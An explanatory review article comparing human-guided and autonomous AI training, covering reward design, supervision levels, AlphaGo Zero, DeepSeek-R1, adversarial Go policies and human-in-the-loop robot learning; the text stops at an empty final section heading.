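# Human guidance and autonomy in the development of AI systems: what each costs and what each gains

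## Which parts of training do people control, and which can run on their own?

Current AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs improve by some measure. People don't set those numbers by hand, but they decide much else about training, and projects differ in how much people keep deciding once it has started. In human-guided development, people keep supplying examples, judgments, tasks or corrections. In autonomous development, the system or an algorithm around it produces its own feedback, tasks or design changes, within aims and limits that people set at the start. Most projects combine the two, in proportions that vary from one part of the work to the next.

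### The training loop

Take a language model that answers questions. Its rule for choosing an answer is its policy. The policy produces an answer, a reward (just a number) scores it, and an update changes the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many questions the policy drifts towards whatever the reward favours, which may or may not be what the developers had in mind. In symbols, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that make the average reward as large as possible:

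$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[R(q,a)]$$

Here $q$ is a question from a collection $D$, $a$ is an answer from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R$ is the reward.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, has the model try each question several times and compares the attempts. Suppose it tries a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its weight. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

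Before any of this, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a lot, but developers have not yet tuned it to follow instructions.

### Where people come in

People have to choose the goal, the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the tasks and the reward. While training runs, they can check what the system is learning, and at the end someone decides whether to release it.

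Software can take over some of these jobs more easily than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that data curation and some kinds of later tuning still require large amounts of human labelling. But models increasingly select data too. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) describes a web crawler that estimates which pages will be useful for training before it fetches them. After crawling 21% of the addresses, it reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection.

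Design has proved harder to hand over to AI, at least in one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI systems worked on each part of the model's development, using a five-point scale. Running experiments and deploying the model reached 4, which means the AI plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set. Designing the architecture and the learning algorithm was generally rated 2 and never above 3. Contributors were rating their own project, so the ratings are weak evidence about other projects.

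The reward is where most of the argument about human guidance takes place. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use those picks to train a second network, the reward model, which scores new answers in people's place. They then train the policy to score well on it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the standard version, in which the reward model $r$ learns from a formula known as Bradley–Terry:

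$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, there is an even chance that a person prefers the first, and if the first scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%.

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program's tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that this removes the cost of collecting preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes human preferences as noisy and inconsistent. Automatic checks are cleaner, but on hard problems they may almost never return a success. They also measure quality narrowly, so a program can pass every test and still be unreadable.

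### One exercise, five levels

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, sort training methods by two questions: where does the feedback come from, and who supplies the tasks and the environment in which the system works on them? Their answer is a ladder of five levels, L0 to L4. A school exercise shows how it works. How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? (The answer is 47. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both.)

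At L0, a person writes both the exercise and its answer, "47". Software may mark the model's attempt by comparing the two numbers, but the method stays at L0 because a person must also supply the answer to the next exercise. The mathematics training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is therefore at L0, the lowest level, even though no person read the model's attempts one by one.

At L1, a person still writes the exercise, but a grader built on human standards can mark any number of attempts. Matching against an answer key doesn't work when an exercise asks for a full argument, because there are many good ways to write one. DeepSeekMath V2 grades proofs with a verifier model that checks whether they are correct, complete and rigorous. RLHF spans the two lowest levels, because each human preference is L0 supervision and the reward model that learns from those preferences is an L1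 grader.

At L2, people still write the exercises but no longer mark the answers. In one method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers the question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. This works if five of eight attempts give the correct answer, 47, but if five fail to subtract the overlap and give 53, training strengthens the mistake. Other L2 methods take their evidence from outside the model. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only when every step follows, though someone must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

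At L3, the system starts writing the exercises. In R-Zero, a "challenger" invents questions and a "solver" attempts each one several times, with the solver's majority answer treated as correct. A challenger rewarded for the solver's failures would drift towards impossible questions, so these systems usually reward questions of medium difficulty. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, a typical reward is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the solver always or never succeeds and highest when it succeeds half the time. Once our exercise becomes easy, the system might replace it with a version using 3, 5 and 7. OpenSIR, another system for mathematics, adds a reward for variety because a question-writer can otherwise keep reusing one template.

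This is a form of self-play. The term originally meant learning by playing against copies of oneself instead of studying human play, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) extends it to models that generate their own tasks. R-Zero only partly reaches L3 in the stricter sense that Yang, Fu and colleagues also use, because its questions change but the setting and the method of checking stay fixed.

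At L4, the question-writer, the marker and the environment would all change together as the solver improved. The system would produce the exercises, the marking scheme and perhaps the checking software, while people would handle only aims, safety limits and independent audits. Yang and colleagues treat this level as an ideal and find no system that reaches it, because existing ones still depend on fixed software, game rules, task sources or goals from outside. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, would go further.

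### What the levels measure

The levels of the ladder measure how much work people must keep doing for learning to continue. Yang and colleagues rule out reading them as a ranking of capability, reliability or safety, and a model trained at L0 can easily be stronger than one trained at L3. The levels also don't count the human knowledge already in the data and tools. Even at the top of the ladder, human intentions still enter through the objectives, the starting data and the audits, though people no longer mark each exercise.

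For this reason no AI system is "naturally developed" in a strict sense. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games, still had rules, a network and a learning algorithm that people gave it. Self-questioning language models inherit much more, because they begin as base models trained on human writing. In some experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, certain models' scores improved even when the rewards were random or depended only on the format of an answer. Such rewards don't measure whether an answer is correct, so training more likely brought out something the base model already had, with some help from the quirks of the update method. Even "self-improvement", as Yang, Xerri and colleagues define it, can involve outside teachers and graders. Their definition requires only that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction.

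Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all studied systems in which software generates the feedback while people audit the results and decide on deployment. Only one annotator classified the papers. The collection may also miss the most autonomous work, because the leading companies publish only part of what they do.

### Steering and overseeing

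Steering, or supplying the material a system learns from, is different from oversight, the ability to check what a system is learning or doing and to correct or stop it. A company could pay people to write a million exercises with answers and never examine what the model learned. Another could let a model write all its own exercises while an engineer reads samples every day and can halt the run.

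Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful test for distinguishing human roles. A person is a "gate" if the process can't produce a result without them, and a "switch" if it runs by default but they can redirect or stop it. The test is meant for systems in operation, but it also applies fairly well to training. The teacher who writes every answer at L0 is a gate, and the engineer who can halt the run is a switch. Gates and switches don't correspond exactly to steering and oversight, because someone who must sign off before release is a gate whose purpose is oversight. Baum and Laux also include people who set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. This kind of control may still work when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

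The person holding the switch also needs the information, skill and authority to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that even deliberate, well-designed oversight can't address every risk. Oversight may get harder as people steer training less, because those who no longer write the tasks or mark the answers lose two ordinary ways of noticing problems.

*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that combines automated training with human approval. The model trains on its own failures in live use, a separate, more powerful model diagnoses those failures, and a person approves each new version before it goes into service. The developers kept the diagnosis separate because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. They call the result self-improving but "not autonomous".

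### Three things that steering might cost

The complaint that human guidance holds AI systems back runs together three claims, and they need different measurements.

Human guidance can make the finished system less accurate than it would have been without it. Researchers test this with questions that were not used in training. When training a model to be safe or to follow human preferences makes it less capable, researchers call the loss an alignment tax.

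Expert labels cost money, and people work more slowly than software. But removing people shifts some of the expense to computing. Self-play needs extra passes to write and check each task, and majority voting needs many attempts at every question. Yang and colleagues warn that verifying a machine-made environment can bring back much of the human work that automation was supposed to save. A fair comparison would count both the human hours and the computing needed to reach the same final score.

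The last is about the range of solutions a system can find, which can shrink unnoticed because accuracy may rise at the same time. Imagine a model that gets 30% of single attempts right on a hundred problems, and solves 90 of them at least once when given a hundred tries at each. After training, it gets 60% of single attempts right but solves only 80 of the problems when given a hundred tries at each. It has become more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems. Yang and colleagues report research that found such narrowing after training with automatic checks, so human judges are not its only source. They also report longer training runs that widened the range on some difficult coding problems and stalled on others. People can also narrow the range through their choice of tasks, because a fixed set of exercises can't reveal a skill that none of them requires.

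## Do systems that learn without human examples end up stronger?

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built Go programs that learned from human games, then built one that learned without any and matched it against the earlier programs.

One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate which side would win. In March 2016 a version known as AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The following year *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind gave this version the rules but no human games, and it began by playing at random.

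### How search and self-play improve each other

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. For any position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

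$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it at the start, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. Early on, the second term dominates, so the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As $N$ grows, that term shrinks and the choice of move depends mostly on $Q$.

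Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%. The simulations reveal a strong reply to A, so A's average falls and the search tries B more often. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through B, the search gives B a probability of 75%. Training then adjusts the network to give B a probability closer to 75% before any search. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead in the game.

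The winner of each game supplies the other half of the lesson. With $z$ as the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and $\pi$ as the probabilities from the search, training reduces

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities $p$ that differ from the search's. The last term keeps the network's settings $\theta$ small, which guards against memorising the training data. An updated network replaced the current best one in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

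### What the matches measured

DeepMind ran this loop for three days without intervening, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the match against Lee Sedol. It used four of Google's specialised chips, compared with AlphaGo Lee's 48.

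That score is a poor measure of how much human games held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also made two improvements to the network that a program trained on human games could have used. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning 75% of games.

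Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves from an online Go server. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The shared design makes this a fairer comparison, but it still favours AlphaGo Zero, because the human-trained network only imitated experts and never practised against itself.

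AlphaGo Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used board features that people had designed by hand. DeepMind trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days, on 29 million games, and it beat Master 89 games to 11. Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858. Because Master differed from Zero in two ways, nobody can tell from this match which of them made it weaker.

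In Go, then, human examples made programs stronger early in training but probably somewhat weaker at the end. Even so, Master, which had started from human games, had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A system can therefore begin with human play and go well past it, provided that something other than imitation drives the later training.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some aspects of Go differently from human players. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn near the beginning, only late in its training.

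DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi and beat leading programs in both. In Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. MuZero later learned its own model of how a game unfolds, whereas the earlier programs had used the exact rules to look ahead. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and set records on Atari video games, but it still needed access to the real games to practise.

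### The case for leaving people out

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton drew on results like these to argue in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. He reasoned that when researchers write their own understanding into a program, they get an immediate and satisfying improvement, but it stays the same size while computing gets cheaper. It also tends to complicate the program in ways that make extra computing harder to use.

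Sutton's examples are chess, where deep search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They fit the rule well, but he picked them himself and doesn't count the cases in which built-in knowledge survived. Some of it survived even in his own examples. He acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, a design that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. AlphaGo Zero also used knowledge that people had built in, namely that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position.

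The lesson is also narrower than people often assume. Sutton criticises building researchers' knowledge into a program, which is different from having the program learn from examples that people supply. The speech recognisers he praises learned from huge training sets of human speech. Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still train a model on all the text that people have ever written.

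Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to relying on human data itself. They argue that strong systems have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve them, and that a system that learns from experts' opinions can't find strategies those experts fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an action, though a person may still report those consequences. For example, they prefer a reward based on how a cake tasted to someone who ate it over one based on an expert's prediction from reading the recipe.

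Their proposal keeps more human guidance than its title suggests. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the system would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then revise it if the user was unhappy with the results. They expect a small amount of human feedback to direct a large amount of autonomous learning. They concede that such systems would leave people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

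Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that practice can multiply human examples a thousandfold, but they describe no version trained without the human proofs, so it doesn't show that those proofs were unnecessary.

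How far the results from Go apply to other problems depends on whether those problems share the features that made Go suitable. Go's rules are exact, so a program can work out where any sequence of moves leads, and every finished game has a certain winner. Programs can also play games quickly, since 4.9 million in three days is about 19 a second. Looking ahead contributed much of the final strength. Without search, the network of the larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below the first published AlphaGo, which did search.

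Few tasks offer all of this. A drug trial takes years and can't be repeated millions of times. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing can succeed in several ways, with no automatic test to pick the best. The video game StarCraft II has a clear winner, but DeepMind's AlphaStar still started from recordings of human games. Silver and Sutton admit that the game-playing systems did not move from simulation to reality. They expect newer systems to do so, but their essay reports no experiment that tests this prediction.

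### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Mathematics and programming fall between Go and drug trials in how easily results can be checked, since software can often verify an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to try something like the AlphaGo Zero experiment on a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a base model and skipped the usual training on worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

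The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response had the right format, not on the reasoning. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Its responses grew longer, and without being shown how, it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

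However, R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in stages. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a natural, conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on a larger mix of examples, including writing and other tasks that don't call for reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

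Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After reasoning practice | After wider examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
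| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The finished R1 follows instructions far better than R1-Zero and is much more useful for programming. In mathematics, it scores about 2 points higher on AIME but more than 9 points lower on the Chinese olympiad problems. It also scores about 4 points lower on graduate-level science questions.

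In the second column, R1 had not yet done its reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero had finished, so the scores there don't prove that human-style examples damaged the model's reasoning. The third column shows R1 after its own practice on reasoning problems. It was still behind R1-Zero on all three mathematics and science tests, which fits the suspicion that the examples narrowed its exploration. The rule about keeping to one language could also account for some of the gap. DeepSeek changed several things from stage to stage, so the table can't show how much each one helped or hurt.

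R1-Zero was also much less of a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero, because it started from a base model. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power do more to bring it out than large-scale human annotation does.

### New abilities, or old ones brought out?

If the potential was there from the start, perhaps R1-Zero's kind of training only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@k. For a model that succeeds with probability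 $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts will almost always look incapable if tested once, but it has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models, as expected. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

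A base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that the base model was already likely to write answers like the trained model's. They concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at reaching correct answers but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning. However, models that had copied the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did solve a wider range of problems than their base. Their new reasoning patterns came from another AI system and not directly from people.

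Other researchers soon disputed this. Wen, Liu and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach correct answers through bad reasoning. When they used another model to check that the reasoning was correct too, trained models kept their lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand, which is more reliable for each answer, but they covered very few problems.

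Other replies concern the training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. In the same year, researchers at Nvidia published *ProRL*, in which they trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, but it gained little on some of the mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, in which the choice or order of training tasks helps the model reach harder ones. This might work because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, but may solve an easier version and build on that.

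Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that typed at random would eventually produce any proof, given an astronomical number of tries. Training that raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in two has, for practical purposes, created an ability. When the chance starts at one in a hundred, the model could already find the answer with repeated tries, although a user who asks once and can't check the answer is still much better off after training. Most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured look like this second kind, but their models were fairly small, so the result doesn't set a limit for the largest systems.

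### Learning rules found by search

All of these systems, including AlphaGo Zero, learned by rules that people designed. In a separate line of research, software searches for the learning rule itself. Sutton recommended this kind of approach when he wrote that people should build in methods of discovery rather than their own discoveries.

AutoML-Zero, which Real, Liang and colleagues at Google described in 2020, started with only empty programs and basic mathematical operations such as addition and multiplication. The software changed programs at random, tested them on small image-sorting tasks, and copied the better ones with further changes. After a very large number of trials, it had reinvented simple neural networks and the standard way of training them. On a test that involved telling pairs of image types apart, its best program scored about 84%, compared with about 82% for a simple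 two-layer network designed by humans. The improvement was small and the comparison network was weak, and human-designed networks could by then handle much harder tasks.

DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, aimed for state-of-the-art performance. People normally write the rule for updating a system as a formula, but DiscoRL uses a neural network instead. This network sets the targets towards which many copies of a game-playing system adjust their predictions and choices. The researchers' software then measures how well the copies played and changes the network so that the next round of learners will do better. In a commentary on the work, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, Lehman (2025) notes that the resulting rule improved as it was trained in more environments.

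On 57 Atari games, the rule averaged 13.86, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This beat the published hand-designed rules, including MuZero's. Those games were used to find the rule, so results on games not used to find it are stronger evidence. It beat published methods on the ProcGen benchmark and did respectably on some other benchmarks, but did not lead on all of them.

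People still chose the games, the scores and the form of the network, and they wrote the rule for improving the network itself. DiscoRL shows that search can beat expert designers at one technical part of the work when a game score gives it a precise target.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

A high score can also hide weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. KataGo learned mainly through self-play, with some hand-designed Go features. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

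The attacking program did this without playing good Go in general. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less effective but didn't remove the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick from the attacking program's games and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He said a human player would easily spot the trap.

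The result makes "stronger" harder to define. An Elo rating treats strength as a single number, so a player who beats a champion ought to beat the people the champion beats. The attacking program beat its target but lost to players the target could beat. Self-play leaves a gap because a program that practises only against versions of itself may rarely face plans those versions wouldn't try.

It's less clear that human examples would have closed the gap. Rings of this kind are rare in human games too, so a program trained on those games might have learned little about how to handle them. KataGo's hand-designed features didn't prevent the failure either. Part of the problem may come from how these networks process the board. The same trick also worked, though less reliably, against other self-trained programs.

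KataGo's developers tried to repair it by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that repair and two of their own: training the program against a succession of new attackers, and replacing its network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker, and most of the attacks that worked were new versions of the ring.

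## When does human guidance make learning faster or better?

A little human help can replace a lot of trial and error when practice is slow and mistakes can cause damage. A robot arm learning to plug in a cable, for example, can't practise millions of times in a few days, as a Go program can, and a clumsy attempt can damage the socket.

A person could guide a robot arm through a task a few times and let it copy the demonstrations. They could also watch it practise and take the controls when it goes wrong, so that it can learn from the corrections. Someone who can't do the task may still be able to pick the better of two attempts, and a system can learn from these comparisons too.

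### Why copying an expert can go wrong

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to train a policy to predict what the expert would do in each situation. But experts rarely get into difficulty, so a policy that drifts slightly off course reaches situations that no demonstration covers, makes more mistakes there, and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner makes a mistake in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert encounters. Its expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

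$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Now suppose the expert also labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, and the learner gets its error rate down to $\varepsilon$ on those. The limit becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if a driver can steer straight back onto the road, but if the car has gone off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and then the second limit is no better than the first.

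With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and $u = 1$, the worst-case limits on extra cost are 100 for the learner that only copies and about 1 for the learner that gets labels for the situations it reaches itself. The first limit doesn't rule out failure at every step, because 100 steps can't cost more than 100. A learner that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and can't recover would spend about 37 of the 100 steps in trouble on average.

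Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, a method in which the learner acts while an expert records what they would have done at each moment. DAgger adds the expert's choices to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. In a kart-racing game, a learner that only copied an expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it studied, because the laps were nearly all alike. A learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

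A similar result appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program. The learner that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so it never showed how to get free. The teacher therefore doesn't have to be human, but its lessons have to cover the mistakes the learner makes.

More recent evidence for this comes from robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two specialist policies each learned to pick up a cube reliably, then each supplied 200 successful attempts to train a general-purpose policy. One specialist's attempts included recoveries from awkward positions that the general policy had got into. The policy trained on those attempts succeeded in all 30 trials, compared with 16 for the policy trained on the other specialist's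 attempts.

Human demonstrations still have an advantage over solo practice when the robot can't yet recover from failure by itself. In another study that Luo, Bai and colleagues review, human demonstrations that began where the robot had failed were more useful on two tasks than randomly chosen ones. Letting the robot practise alone from the same starting points gave no comparable benefit. If the robot never recovers during practice, it has no successful examples to learn from.

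### Correcting robots while they practise

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined human help with reinforcement learning in a system called HIL-SERL. For most tasks, a person first records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and a classifier trained on examples of success and failure gives it a reward of 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. The person watches and takes over with a hand controller when the arm gets stuck or is about to go wrong, often at first and hardly at all by the end.

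HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard and fitting a timing belt, usually over 100 test trials per task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took 6. Policies trained only to imitate people averaged 49.7% success, even though on most tasks they had similar amounts of human demonstration and correction. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. The corrections showed these policies how to handle unfamiliar situations, but imitation gave them no way to improve on the person's movements.

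On three tasks, Luo, Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the human help. The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations to compensate:

| Task (success rate, %) | Imitation only | No human data | Demonstrations, no corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Memory card insertion | 29 | 0 | 48 | 100 |
| Dashboard assembly | 41 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

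The robot never succeeded without human data. Demonstrations were enough for the flip, a quick movement that is hard to correct halfway through, but even 200 demonstrations were useless for the dashboard task without corrections.

Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, got an average success rate of 58.0% on five tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, got between 0% and 16.7% on five others, and an imitation-based method did better on all five. Both groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own new method, on different robots and tasks, so neither result shows that the original ones were wrong, but other laboratories probably shouldn't expect 100% success after an afternoon's work.

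### Who earned the reward?

One likely reason for the weaker results is how the robot learns from a rescue. Suppose the arm misses the socket and keeps pushing against the case, so a person takes over and plugs in the cable ten steps later. The attempt counts as a success, and ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for it back through the earlier actions, reducing the credit slightly at each step. At 3% a step, the robot's last bad push still gets about 74% of the full reward. The robot may therefore learn to push against the case, even though this leads to success only when someone is there to help.

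Luo, Xu and colleagues had already warned against long rescues that finish the task, because they make the robot overestimate how well it is doing. Liu and colleagues tried to correct the credit with a program that looks for a stretch before the takeover when the task stopped progressing, then lowers the value assigned to the robot's actions there. Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63, and the share of steps in which the person had to control the robot fell from 47.1% to 32.3%.

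To make human corrections more useful for training, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends keeping the robot's original actions along with the human's changes and the outcome. If developers save only the smooth movement after a takeover, a model trained on the recording may treat the person's actions as the policy's.

The person's action may not be much better than the robot's, either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised simulated robots. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. People tended to step in when progress had stalled, so the intervention is a useful signal even if their next movement isn't the best one available.

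It makes sense to let a robot depart from human actions as it improves. Luo, Wang and colleagues use those actions to define a region in which the robot can search freely for better ones. On their five tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. In a cable-routing test, they added a lasting penalty for departing from an action learned from people. After about 70 minutes, success was 45% with the penalty and 90% without it, though they trained only one robot policy each way. The region could also limit success, since removing it on a gear-assembly task raised success from 95% to 100%.

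*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) handles the same problem by comparing the robot's own action with a recorded one, often a human correction, and training the policy towards whichever has the higher estimated value. Luo, Bai and colleagues report that this method reached 99% success at inserting a USB plug after half an hour, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%.

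### Learning from comparisons

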